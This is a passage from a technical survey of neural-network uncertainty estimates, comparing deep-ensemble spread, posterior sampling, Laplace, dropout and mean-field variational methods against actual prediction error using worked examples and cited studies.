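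Lee and colleagues show that a correct prior gives the stated coverage even when the data are too weak to overwhelm it, and their result applies to intervals of this kind. Their target is a weighted sum of the coefficients, $q^\top\beta$, the expected label for an input with features $q$. The data are weak in the sense that the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/\sigma^2$ stay bounded, where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs. In the paper's one-parameter example, $n$ observations with mean $\theta$ and variance 1 eventually determine $\theta$, but if their mean is $h/\sqrt n$, no estimator ever determines $h$, and the posterior remains a reweighted version of the prior.

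The posterior of $q^\top\beta$ becomes Gaussian as $p$ grows, which makes it possible to calculate the coverage even if the true coefficients are independent draws from a distribution other than the prior. The main requirement on $q$ is that no single coefficient dominates the sum. By the central limit theorem, the shape of the prior then stops mattering as $p$ grows, but the prior still affects the posterior's centre and width. The result does not apply to inputs whose predictions depend mostly on one or two coefficients. It also requires the noise variance to be known.

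The coverage here is an average over datasets and over draws of the coefficients, so 95% isn't guaranteed for every fixed truth. It also depends on the prior's errors not all lying along $q$. Suppose the buildings' deviations vary as much as under the prior but are centred on 0.2 instead of zero, perhaps because the norm is out of date. This adds only 4% to the average squared deviation, and the interval for a single building hardly changes. The interval for the *average* deviation is much less reliable, because shrinkage pulls every estimate down by an extra 0.1 and averaging can't remove an error that all the buildings share. With 100 buildings, the 95% interval for the average covers the truth about 71% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost never does.

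## What disagreement between separately trained networks measures

So far the spread has come from an exactly calculated posterior. Nobody can calculate that posterior for a deep network of realistic size, so many users train several networks on the same data and treat the disagreement between their predictions as the uncertainty. This *ensemble spread* is often larger where predictions are worse. But it comes from the randomness of training. In the cases that theory covers, its size depends heavily on choices, such as the network's width, that barely change the error of the average prediction.

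### How a deep ensemble works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard recipe. The modeller starts $M$ copies of one network from different random weights (they recommend five) and trains each on the full dataset in a different random order. Each network has two outputs, a predicted mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a predicted label variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, and training maximises the Gaussian likelihood of the labels. The prediction is the average of the means, $\bar\mu(x)$, and the predictive variance is

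$$\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2(x)+\frac1M\sum_m\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2 .$$

The first term is the learned label noise and the second is the ensemble spread. Different random starts are enough to make the networks disagree because a deep network's training loss has many minima. Training each network on its own resample of the data made the results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

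The intuitive reason to read the second term as uncertainty is that networks that fit the data should give roughly the same prediction where the data settle the answer, but are free to differ elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues supported this by training ensembles on handwritten digits and then showing them letters. The combined predictions became less confident as the ensemble grew. Another method, which randomly switches off neurons in a single network, remained highly confident about some of the letters.

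A common shortcut is to train five networks on squared error and use the variance between their predictions as the whole predictive variance. In one test, on a dataset for predicting the release year of songs, the resulting 80% intervals contained only about 20% of the test values. If the errors were roughly Gaussian, the variance between the networks was only about 4% of the mean squared error. This comparison is harsh because the test values include label noise and the variance between networks does not. The result rules out using that variance alone to build intervals for new labels, but it does not show how far the variance was from the squared error in the predicted function.

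Another of their datasets gives a cleaner comparison because its labels, the energy needs of simulated buildings, contain no measurement noise. Five networks trained on squared error had an average negative log-likelihood of 9.54 (lower is better), while five networks with a learned variance scored 1.38. A single network with a learned variance scored 1.61, so most of the improvement came from learning the variance rather than from disagreement between networks. The score of 9.54 is partly due to the small ensemble. A variance estimated from five predictions has a relative standard error of about 70%, and the likelihood heavily penalises inputs where all five networks agree on a wrong answer. Increasing the ensemble to ten networks trained on squared error lowered the score only to 6.70.

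### The error that all members share

An exact identity limits what disagreement can reveal. For members $f_1,\dots,f_M$ with average $\bar f$, and for any true value $f$,

$$\frac1M\sum_m (f_m-f)^2=(\bar f-f)^2+\frac1M\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2 .$$

The average squared error of the ensemble members equals the squared error of their mean plus the spread. This follows from writing $f_m-f$ as $(f_m-\bar f)+(\bar f-f)$, squaring, and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean sum to zero.

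Suppose five networks predict a building's electricity use as 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 kilowatt-hours, and the true expected use is 45. The networks' average squared error is 25.4, the squared error of their mean prediction is 25, and the spread, measured as variance, is 0.4. If the true value were 40, the spread would still be 0.4. The spread measures how much averaging the networks reduces the squared error, on average, compared with picking one at random. It contains no information about the error that remains after averaging.

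The same identity holds for class probabilities if the error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies deep ensembles to El Niño forecasts, uses the spread of the class probabilities to measure model uncertainty and notes that, at every input, this spread equals the improvement from averaging the networks' predictions.

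In a large ensemble, the spread matches the error of the mean only if the correlation between members' errors is one half. If each member has expected squared error $v$ and the errors of any two members have correlation $c$, the error of the mean is $cv$ and the spread is $(1-c)v$. When $c$ is 0.9, the error is nine times the spread. Nothing in the training procedure pushes $c$ towards one half, and networks with the same architecture and data often share most of their errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

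Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, identify where the shared part of the error comes from by splitting a network's error into a limit on what the architecture can represent, variation between datasets, and variation between training runs. Averaging $M$ networks divides the variance between training runs by $M$ but does not change the variance between datasets. All members see the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects only the variation between runs.

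The building example shows how large the omission can be. If five analysts fit the same ridge regression to the same four readings, they get the same answer, because the objective has a single minimum. The ensemble spread is zero, while the posterior spread and the average error over a matched population of buildings are both 0.20.

### What an infinite ensemble converges to

A random-features model also has a single minimum for its output weights, but each ensemble member has a different random first layer, so the members disagree. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) use this model to work out what the disagreement measures in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*.

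Each member has $D$ random features and is trained on $n$ examples, with $D>n$. Training uses no penalty and starts the output weights at zero, so it finds the smallest weights $\theta$ that fit every label exactly. Let $k(x,x')$ be the average product of a random feature's values at $x$ and $x'$. Let $K$ be the matrix of these averages for all pairs of training inputs, and let $k(x)$ be the vector of averages between $x$ and each training input.

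The value of any feature at a new input $x$ has two parts. One part is a fixed linear combination of that feature's values at the training inputs, with coefficients $K^{-1}k(x)$. The other is a remainder $r(x)\,u$, where $u$ has mean square 1 and is uncorrelated with those values. Since every member fits the labels exactly, its prediction is

$$h(x)=k(x)^\top K^{-1}y+\frac{r(x)}{\sqrt D}\sum_{j=1}^D u_j\theta_j .$$

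The first term, the prediction of a single infinitely wide model, is the same for all members. All of the spread between members comes from the second term.

Dern and colleagues' main theorem is that the second term averages to exactly zero, so an infinite ensemble of finite networks makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. This extends Jacot and colleagues' result for Gaussian features, where $u$ is independent of the feature's values at the training inputs. The new theorem allows $u$ to depend on those values, which is more realistic. For example, with ReLU features and more training examples than input dimensions, those values usually determine the random weights, and therefore $u$.

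The theorem is slightly too strong as stated. Suppose there is one training example, and a feature's value there is 0.85 or 1.13 with equal probability. Let $u$ be 1.13 in the first case and −0.85 in the second. The feature and $u$ are uncorrelated and meet the paper's conditions, but with two features per member the second term averages $0.146\,r(x)\,y$ instead of zero. The proof assumes that giving the terms of a sum different weights cannot make the sum larger, which is false when the terms have different signs. This matters little in practice because the bias shrinks like $1/D$, so its square shrinks much faster than the spread. With 200 features in the same example, the squared bias is about 0.04% of the spread.

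The simulations differ from the theorem by no more than such a small bias would allow. In one of them, 10,000 ReLU models with 200 features each were trained on the same six points, and their average prediction showed no visible difference from that of the infinitely wide model. The predictions no longer matched when the researchers placed 15 training points close together, which made the individual fits numerically unstable.

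The ensemble spread is therefore very nearly the expected squared distance between one member's prediction and the prediction of the infinitely wide model. It estimates how much the prediction would change if the modeller made the network much larger. It leaves out the error of the infinitely wide model, which all members share.

### How width changes the spread

For Gaussian features, this distance has an exact formula. Given the features' values at the training inputs, the $u_j$ are independent standard normal variables, so the second term above has variance $r(x)^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2/D$. The average of $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/D$ over random first layers is $y^\top K^{-1}y/(D-n-1)$, provided that $D>n+1$, which gives

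$$\text{ensemble spread}=r(x)^2\,\frac{y^\top K^{-1}y}{D-n-1},\qquad r(x)^2=k(x,x)-k(x)^\top K^{-1}k(x).$$

This matches Dern and colleagues' formula. It is the same variation between first layers that adds to a finite network's error in Jacot and colleagues' formula.

The quantity $r(x)^2$ is also the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with covariance $k$ and no label noise. If empirical Bayes sets the scale of that process, as in ridge regression, the scale is $y^\top K^{-1}y/n$. Dividing one spread by the other gives

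$$\frac{\text{ensemble spread}}{\text{posterior spread}}=\frac{n}{D-n-1}.$$

With 100 training examples, the ensemble spread equals the posterior spread at 201 features. It falls to about 11% of the posterior spread at 1,000 features and about 1% at 10,000.

The building forecaster from the random-features section shows how this compares with the error. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 and almost no penalty, the network's own posterior spread was 0.345 at every width below. The same formulas give the following values for an infinite ensemble of such networks.

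| Features per example | Ensemble spread | Error of the ensemble mean | Error ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.092 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.092 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.0035 | 0.092 | 26 |

The ensemble makes equally good predictions in every row, but its spread falls by a factor of about 100. Spread and error are equal at roughly 4.75 features per example, a ratio that has no special significance for the forecasting problem. A user who found a good match between spread and error at one width and then moved to a larger network would become overconfident.

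With Gaussian features, the ensemble spread is a fixed multiple of the posterior spread at every input, so both rank inputs in the same order. Dern and colleagues show that this proportionality can fail for other features. They construct two test inputs with the same $r(x)^2$ but ensemble spreads that differ by a factor of 16/9. Their example has one training point and one feature per member, so it isn't overparameterised, but a direct calculation gives the same ratio for very wide members, except that the other input has the larger spread. In their simulations with ReLU features, the ensemble spread and the posterior spread varied quite differently across the input range.

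### One large network or several small ones

If the spread measures the effect of extra capacity, a user might do better to use the same amount of computing for one larger network. Dern and colleagues give a bound on the difference between $M$ networks with $D$ features each and one network with $MD$ features. The bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as the networks grow, so it doesn't prove that the two converge. The Gaussian formula, which is more informative, implies that with 100 examples, averaging five networks of 1,000 features leaves 9% more variance from the random first layers than one network of 5,000 features. With only 200 features per network, closer to the interpolation threshold, averaging five networks leaves 82% more of this variance than one network of 1,000 features.

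Dern and colleagues also trained all layers of ordinary networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices. Once the members of an ensemble had more parameters than there were training examples, the ensemble's predictions became close to those of a single large network, and the two had similar errors for the same number of parameters. Contrary to the theory, two large ensembles agreed with each other more closely than two large single networks did, perhaps because large networks are less stable to train. These experiments compare predictions and errors, so they support the claim about the ensemble mean more directly than the claim about the spread.

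In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with a single larger network of almost the same accuracy. The ensemble's largest improvements over one small network were mostly on images where the larger network also improved. The spread among the ensemble's members equals the ensemble's improvement over its average member, so it was highest where extra capacity helped. Dern and colleagues cite *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) as further evidence that ensembles offer little that a larger network doesn't.

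Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement adds information about unfamiliar data. They trained 13 ensembles and measured disagreement on ordinary test images and on images that came from other sources or were artificially distorted. Disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar images. But among images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, it differed by at most a few percentage points between the two kinds. The individual networks' uncertainty therefore already accounted for the rise.

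This is a strong argument against training an ensemble of classifiers only to measure their disagreement. It applies less directly to regression. A classifier outputs a probability for every class, but a regression network trained on squared error gives no estimate of its uncertainty, so disagreement may be the only signal its user has. Abe and colleagues agree that an ensemble is more accurate and better calibrated than its individual members.

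### Spread from the random starting function

The shrinking spread in the width example depends on starting the output weights at zero. Real networks usually start with random weights in every layer, so before training each one already computes a random function $f_0(x)$. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, show that part of this function can survive training. For a very wide network that gradient descent trains on squared error until it fits the labels, the final prediction is

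$$f(x)=f_0(x)+Q(x)\,\big(y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs. The row of numbers $Q(x)$ describes how strongly a correction at each training input carries over to $x$. Training removes the random function at the training inputs, but far from them the corrections are weak and much of $f_0(x)$ remains. The resulting spread is the variance of $f_0(x)-Q(x)f_0(X)$. It does not go to zero as the network widens, and it does not depend on the labels.

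In a network of finite width, $Q(x)$ also varies between members. This variation adds terms to the spread. These terms shrink in proportion to one over the width, and some of them depend on the labels. A modeller can remove the spread that comes from the starting functions by subtracting each network's starting function from its output throughout training. The members then disagree only because of the terms that shrink with width.

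The size of the surviving part depends on the scale of the starting weights, which modellers usually choose to make training stable. Doubling every member's starting function would make this part of the spread four times as large and leave the average prediction unchanged. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives the simplest case, a linear model with more weights than examples. Gradient descent changes the weights only within the span of the training inputs, so each member keeps its starting weights in the directions orthogonal to that span. If the starting weights have variance $\alpha^2$, the ensemble spread at an input $x$ is $\alpha^2$ times the squared length of the part of $x$ in those directions. If the prior variance of each weight is $\tau^2$ and the labels have no noise, the posterior spread is $\tau^2$ times the same squared length, so the two agree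 only if $\alpha=\tau$.

Young also describes the opposite failure, in which the networks agree even though uncertainty remains. Suppose that every training example comes from one region, and that the labels in a second region all equal the result of a single hidden coin flip. The best prediction for the second region is 50%. Networks that have learned to predict 50% there will agree perfectly, even though a single observation from that region would reveal all its labels. This applies mainly to models trained across many related datasets, since training on one dataset gives an ordinary network no basis for learning to predict 50% in a region it has never seen.

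### Building an ensemble that samples a posterior

These formulas also show when an ensemble's members are draws from a posterior. If gradient descent trains only the last layer of a very wide network, and the output weights start at random values, $Q(x)$ minimises the variance of $f_0(x)-Q(x)f_0(X)$. That minimum is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process without label noise, whose prior is the distribution of untrained networks. Training all the layers generally gives a different $Q(x)$, and the spread is then larger than this posterior's. In the random-features model, where only the last layer is trained, starting the output weights at zero instead of at random values leaves almost no spread.

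When the labels are noisy, each member also needs its own noise. In linear regression the recipe has three steps:

1. Draw a set of weights from the prior.
2. Add fresh noise to every training label, with the variance that the model assumes.
3. Fit the altered labels with the usual ridge penalty, but penalise the distance from the drawn weights instead of the distance from zero.

In the building example, each analyst would add independent noise of variance 1 to each of the four readings and shrink the estimate towards a random draw from the prior. The estimate is then the sum of five numbers divided by 5. The four noise terms and the draw each have variance 1, so the variance between analysts is $5/25=0.20$, which equals the posterior variance. Young credits this sample-then-optimise approach to Osband and colleagues (2018). An ordinary deep ensemble adds no noise to the data and usually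 has no penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values, and the scale of those values is chosen for reasons other than matching a prior. Even an ensemble that follows the recipe exactly has all the posterior's problems, including a spread of the wrong size if the prior is wrong.

Someone who doesn't want to specify a prior can directly measure how much predictions vary between datasets. Huang and colleagues first remove the variation between training runs. They train a second network from the same starting weights on labels that equal the average output of an untrained network, and use the result to correct the first network's prediction. Combining this correction with methods that retrain on parts or resamples of the data gives confidence intervals from as few as four trained networks. The guarantee is for very wide networks and large samples, and assumes the architecture can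 closely represent the true function.

### Evidence that the spread is useful

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) splits the variance between retrained networks into a part due to the sampled data and a part due to random training. In its experiments, the second part, which ensembles capture, appears to be larger, and the paper attributes the success of deep ensembles to this. If that holds widely, an ensemble misses less than half of the variance. But that variance doesn't include the bias that all the networks share, so the total error could still be much larger than the ensemble's spread.

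A second reply is that many users need only a ranking. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how often a random unfamiliar image has a larger spread than a random familiar one. For fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, this probability was 0.974 when the unfamiliar images showed clothing. It fell to 0.924 when the researchers subtracted the starting functions, and rose to 0.988 when those functions were the only difference between members. The leftover starting function was the most useful part of the spread here, presumably because more of it survives far from the training data. But for a larger convolutional network trained on photographs, subtracting the starting functions improved the ranking on most of the test sets. A good ranking therefore depends on how well the source of randomness suits the data, and a modeller can't assume that a method that ranks well with one architecture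 will do so with another.

With some architectures, separately trained networks disagree too little for their disagreement to be of much use in ranking predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies networks that make predictions about connected objects, such as the sensors in a road network. Separately trained members converged to very similar functions, and in regression their disagreement was tiny compared with the label noise they predicted. Under distribution shift the errors grew, but the ensemble's likelihood score was less than 3% better than a single network's. On one dataset, a Gaussian process that reported much more model uncertainty achieved a better likelihood. This suggests that the networks agreed because they had all learned nearly the same function, not because the data left little doubt about the answer.

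## What approximate posteriors report

An ensemble doesn't need a posterior. The other common methods approximate one, and each can make the spread wider or narrower than the exact posterior's. If the exact posterior is too wide for the data, a method that narrows it could bring the spread closer to the error by accident. With a matched prior, the exact spread equals the average error, so any bias in the approximate spread makes it differ from that error. The building example, with four readings and an exact spread of 0.20, is therefore a convenient test case.

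### Sampling with Hamiltonian and Langevin dynamics

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior density. In each round, the particle gets a random push and slides for a while, and the algorithm accepts or rejects its end point by a rule that corrects for simulation error. In a long enough run, the accepted parameter settings are draws from the exact posterior, and the variance of their predictions estimates the posterior spread.

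The computation required is extreme. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 specialised chips, and a single draw could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. To check the result, they compared the variation between separate runs with the variation within each run. The two were nearly equal for about 91% of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The predictions were mostly similar across runs, even though some individual weights differed greatly.

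Langevin dynamics takes less computation. It moves the weights down the gradient in small steps with added random noise, estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and usually leaves out the accept-or-reject step. Both shortcuts tend to widen the posterior. The random choice of batches adds more noise, and without the accept-or-reject step, the sampler doesn't correct for finite steps that overshoot. For a Gaussian posterior with variance $v$, the simplest Langevin sampler with step size $h$ settles at a variance of $v/(1-h/4v)$. In the building example, a step of 0.2 would turn the spread of 0.20 into 0.27.

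A sampler can also produce too little spread if it starts at a trained network and stays nearby, because its draws leave out the functions it never reaches. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that the starting point and the limited number of draws usually cause more error than the step size does. They also argue that sampling now takes roughly as long as the initial training. In their regression example, predicting aerofoil noise, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match the predictive likelihood of one sampling run. Sampling also scored better than an ensemble for an image classifier with 11 million parameters. These scores rate the whole predictive distribution, including the label noise, so they don't show whether the posterior spread matched the error.

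### Laplace approximations and Bayesian last layers

The Laplace approximation takes an ordinary trained network, measures how sharply the training objective curves around the trained weights, and represents the posterior by a Gaussian centred there with the same curvature. This is exact for linear regression with a Gaussian prior. In a deep network, the Gaussian covers only one of the posterior's peaks, which tends to make the spread too small. The spread can also be too large, because the Gaussian extends as far as the curvature at its centre implies, even if the fit deteriorates much sooner.

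A common variant replaces the network with its first-order expansion in the weights. The model is then a Bayesian linear regression whose features are the gradients of the output with respect to each weight, so the earlier results on ridge regression apply directly. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the spread of this linearised version approaches the classical $1/n$ rate as the data grow.

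A Bayesian last layer restricts the posterior to the output weights. Like the random-features posterior, it treats the features as known, so its spread is usually narrower than the full posterior's, unless the trained features give an unusually wide last layer.

### Dropout at test time

Dropout switches off random neurons during training. If it is left on at test time, running the network many times gives different predictions, and users read their variance as the posterior spread. This method is formally connected to the variational methods described below. But the modeller chooses the dropout rate, and in the simplest case that rate fixes the spread no matter how much data there is.

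Suppose a model of the building has one weight, which dropout switches off half the time and doubles otherwise to keep the average unchanged. If the readings average 1, the squared training error is lowest at a weight of 0.5. The output is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its variance is 0.25, close to the exact spread of 0.20 for four readings. With 4,000 readings, the exact spread would be about 0.00025, but dropout would still give 0.25. Lowering the dropout rate to 10% would change the variance to 0.09.

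In a large network, the effects of randomly dropping neurons partly average out, and training can make neurons redundant with one another, so the predictive spread can shrink as data accumulate. The spread can be too wide or too narrow, depending on the dropout rate, the architecture and the amount of data.

### Mean-field variational inference

*Variational inference* chooses the closest match to the posterior from a simpler family of distributions. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none. The *mean-field* version gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. This makes the approximate posterior over the weights too narrow, as textbooks say, but *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that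 the predictive spread can be too wide on inputs that resemble the training data.

In Bayesian linear regression, the exact posterior and its mean-field approximation both have exact formulas. The mean-field posterior has the correct mean, so the point predictions are unaffected. It gives each weight the variance that weight would have if all the others were known, which is never more than the true variance. But it also drops the correlations between weights that make predictions on familiar inputs precise. If the data determine the sum of two weights but not their difference, an overestimate of one goes with an underestimate of the other, and the two errors cancel in the sum. The mean-field posterior misses this cancellation because it treats the weights as independent.

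Splitting the building's deviation into $P$ weights shows the size of the effect. Each weight has prior variance 1, and the prediction is $(w_1+\dots+w_P)/\sqrt P$. This leaves the prior on the deviation and the exact spread of 0.20 unchanged, but the mean-field variance of every weight, and so of the prediction, is $1/(1+4/P)$. For an unfamiliar input, the prediction would depend on a combination of weights that the readings don't inform, such as $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$.

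| Weights | Familiar input: exact | Familiar input: mean-field | Unfamiliar input: exact | Unfamiliar input: mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With two weights, the mean-field spread does not show that one input is five times as uncertain as the other. With 100 weights, the spread is almost the same as the prior's, and on familiar inputs it is nearly five times the average error. Odgers and colleagues prove that the spread returns to the prior's when the training inputs all lie along one diagonal line. The result requires the overall length of the inputs to stay fixed as weights are added, as it does here.

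Two of their results hold more generally. If new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, and the prior treats all directions alike, the average mean-field spread is at least as large as the exact one. Along the principal directions of the exact posterior, the ratio of mean-field to exact variance averages exactly 1. So if the spread is too narrow in many directions, it must be far too wide in a few, including the direction in which the training data vary most. A Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, as is common in large networks to save computation, has the same variances as the mean-field approximation in linear regression, and therefore the same bias.

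The experiments agree with the theory where an exact posterior is available. When Odgers and colleagues fitted a curve with 16 and then 1,024 fixed basis functions, the exact spread barely changed, but the mean-field spread became much wider. On real regression datasets with 500 basis functions, the mean-field variance best matched the exact predictions when multiplied by a factor below 1 for familiar inputs and a higher factor, often above 1, for unfamiliar ones.

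They also trained two neural networks, with 16 and 512 neurons per layer, on data from a sine curve. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider intervals where it had seen data. The theory predicts this, but nobody knows the exact posterior of either network, so part of the difference could come from the exact posteriors themselves.

### When a wide network returns to its prior

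In linear regression, mean-field inference at least keeps the right prediction, but it can lose that too once several layers have uncertain weights. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, calculate this effect for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. They build on a proof by Coker and colleagues that covers activations such as the hyperbolic tangent.

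The objective in variational inference rewards fitting the data and penalizes departing from the prior. In a wide network, the penalty for moving the weights far enough to change the prediction exceeds the reward for the better fit, so the best mean-field solution leaves the mean of every weight at zero. For the building example with readings that average 1, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 16 hidden neurons. Above that, the prediction is exactly 0, whereas the exact posterior mean is about 0.8. The spread is 0.70 at 17 neurons and approaches the prior variance of 1 as the network widens.

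In the limit, the spread matches the error again, even though the network has learned nothing. It predicts zero for every building, which gives an average squared error of 1 over a matched population, and the reported spread is also 1.

The usual remedy is to reduce the weight on the penalty by a factor $T$ below 1, which is equivalent to assuming a noise variance of $T\sigma^2$. Zhang and Randrianarisoa find that the prediction and the spread need $T$ to fall at different rates as the number of hidden neurons $M$ grows, so no power law for $T$ gets both right. If $T$ falls like $1/\sqrt M$, a suitable constant gives the right prediction, but the spread stays at its prior value. If $T$ falls like $1/M$, the spread can be right, but the prediction is the least-squares fit, with no shrinkage. For the building, the first rate gives a prediction of 0.8 with a spread of 1, and the second gives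 a prediction of 1 with a spread of 0.20.

### Uncertainty about weights and uncertainty about predictions

Many different settings of a network's weights can represent the same function, so the weights may stay uncertain after the data have determined the function. The variance of individual weights, which some software reports, is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the network has learned.

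*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and more neurons than the true function needs. "Overparametrized" here refers to the surplus neurons, and there may still be more training examples than weights. Suppose one neuron with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 2 would be enough, contributing $4\max(x,0)$. Two neurons can produce the same function if one contributes a share $c$ and the other $1-c$, with input and output weights both equal to $2\sqrt c$ for the first and $2\sqrt{1-c}$ for the second. The function and the sum of squared weights are the same for every $c$ between 0 and 1, so neither the data nor a Gaussian prior favours one split over another.

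The posterior therefore never narrows to a single value of $c$. With a single input, as here, every share from 0 to 1 remains equally likely however many examples there are. With five inputs, the shares concentrate somewhat around one half, with a standard deviation of 0.19, but more data don't narrow them further. The predictive spread still goes to zero, because all of these settings make the same predictions.

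Simulations with 64 to 16,384 examples and up to eight times as many neurons as necessary produced the predicted distribution of shares. In the networks without surplus neurons, the predictions converged to the true function, but the total variance of the weights stayed constant because the neurons can still be reordered. A single sampling run rarely moved between these orderings, but this does not make its predictions worse.

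Shared neurons also create a problem for the Laplace approximation. The training objective is completely flat along the curve of possible splits, so a Gaussian with the same curvature would have infinite variance in that direction. The linearised version avoids this because shifting the split doesn't change the predictions to first order.

In a Bayesian last layer, the weight variance can rise as the network learns from more data. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* describes networks that predict properties of molecules, with ordinary trained layers followed by a mean-field output layer with 64 inputs. As the training set grew from 1% to 20% of the available data, the average standard deviation of the output weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, while both the prediction error and the predictive spread fell. The same pattern appeared across 30 runs and on five other molecular datasets.

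The formula for the spread shows how this can happen. If $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its output weight, the spread is

$$\sum_i z_i^2\sigma_i^2 .$$

Doubling a weight's standard deviation leaves the predictive spread unchanged if its feature shrinks by half. The penalty for departing from the prior pushes the weights' standard deviations up towards the prior's value of 1, and the trained layers can compensate by changing the features. In these networks, the features moved towards outputs with small $\sigma_i$ as the amount of data increased.

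When the researchers added a term to the training objective that discouraged this alignment, both the spread and the error increased, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't isolate it. A term that encouraged alignment reduced the spread and left accuracy unchanged. This is a reason for caution in using the spread to estimate error, since a change in the training objective can alter the spread without altering the error.

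### How the spread changes with data and model size

Rosso and colleagues measured how the spread changes with training set size for dropout, ensembles, sampling and variational methods. Most of their networks were classifiers, so they measured the spread as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In most settings the spread fell roughly as a power of the number of examples, but the exponent varied with the method, the architecture and the training procedure.

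Many of these curves are based on four training sets, from 25% to 100% of the data. Almost any smooth decline looks like a power law over such a short range. A stronger test used a small network and artificial training sets of 100 to a million examples. A line fitted to the results from the smaller sets predicted the spread on the larger ones well.

There were also exceptions. When dropout was combined with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the training loss, the spread increased with more data. In a language model fine-tuned with a Laplace approximation, the spread stayed about the same, probably because the earlier training used far more data than the fine-tuning.

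Model size had no consistent effect on the spread. In one family of image classifiers, the spread rose with the number of parameters under a variational method but not under dropout. In vision transformers with dropout, it fell with exponents smaller than 0.2 in magnitude, so doubling the number of parameters reduced the spread by less than 13%.

Rosso and colleagues conclude that the spread is typically too big to ignore, even with large datasets. This holds for the reported spread, but some of that spread may come from the method, as with a fixed dropout rate. Their study also doesn't compare the spread with the error. Errors follow power laws too, and *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds them for both the mean and the variance of an ensemble's test loss. If the error fell like $n^{-0.5}$ and the spread like $n^{-1}$, ten times as much data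 would roughly triple the ratio of error to spread. A good match on a small training set may therefore not hold on a larger one.

Exact calculations for trained networks are just becoming possible. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) study a two-layer network with a trained first layer and about as many examples as weights. Another network of the same design generates the labels, and the prior matches the distribution of that network's weights. Their calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that gives precise predictions without a full proof.

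Because the prior is matched, the calculated error of the Bayesian average, excluding label noise, is also the average posterior spread. It doesn't decline at a steady rate as examples are added. With few examples, the posterior identifies only combinations of the true network's weights. With more, individual hidden neurons begin to align with the true ones, starting with those that affect the output most. If all the neurons affect the output equally, nearly all of them align at a single threshold.

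Zou and Reeves (2026), in *Gaussian Comparison Theorems for High-Dimensional Posterior Inference*, treat posterior error and posterior variance as separate quantities, which allows for the model being wrong. They note that either can jump at such a transition and that the variance need not vanish in high dimensions.

A sampler may not find the aligned solutions. In Barbier and colleagues' experiments, the time HMC and a standard optimiser needed to reach them appeared to grow exponentially with the number of inputs for some target functions. The equality of spread and error applies to the whole posterior, so it isn't guaranteed for a sampler that misses the most important region. Comparing separate runs wouldn't reveal the problem if they all missed the same region.

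### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that artificially sharpening the posterior improved predictions, whereas it should make them worse if the exact posterior is the best available summary of what the data show. They raised the posterior density to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a *temperature*. Setting $T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and as $T$ approaches zero the distribution concentrates on the MAP estimate. A temperature of 1/10 is like counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power.

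The *cold posterior effect* occurs when sampling at a temperature below 1 gives better predictions than sampling from the ordinary posterior, which has temperature 1. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, Langevin sampling gave clearly better accuracy and likelihood at temperatures below 1/10 than at 1. Even at 1/10,000, the sampled networks' combined predictions were better than those of a single network trained in the usual way, which were better than the ordinary posterior's. For a classifier of film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

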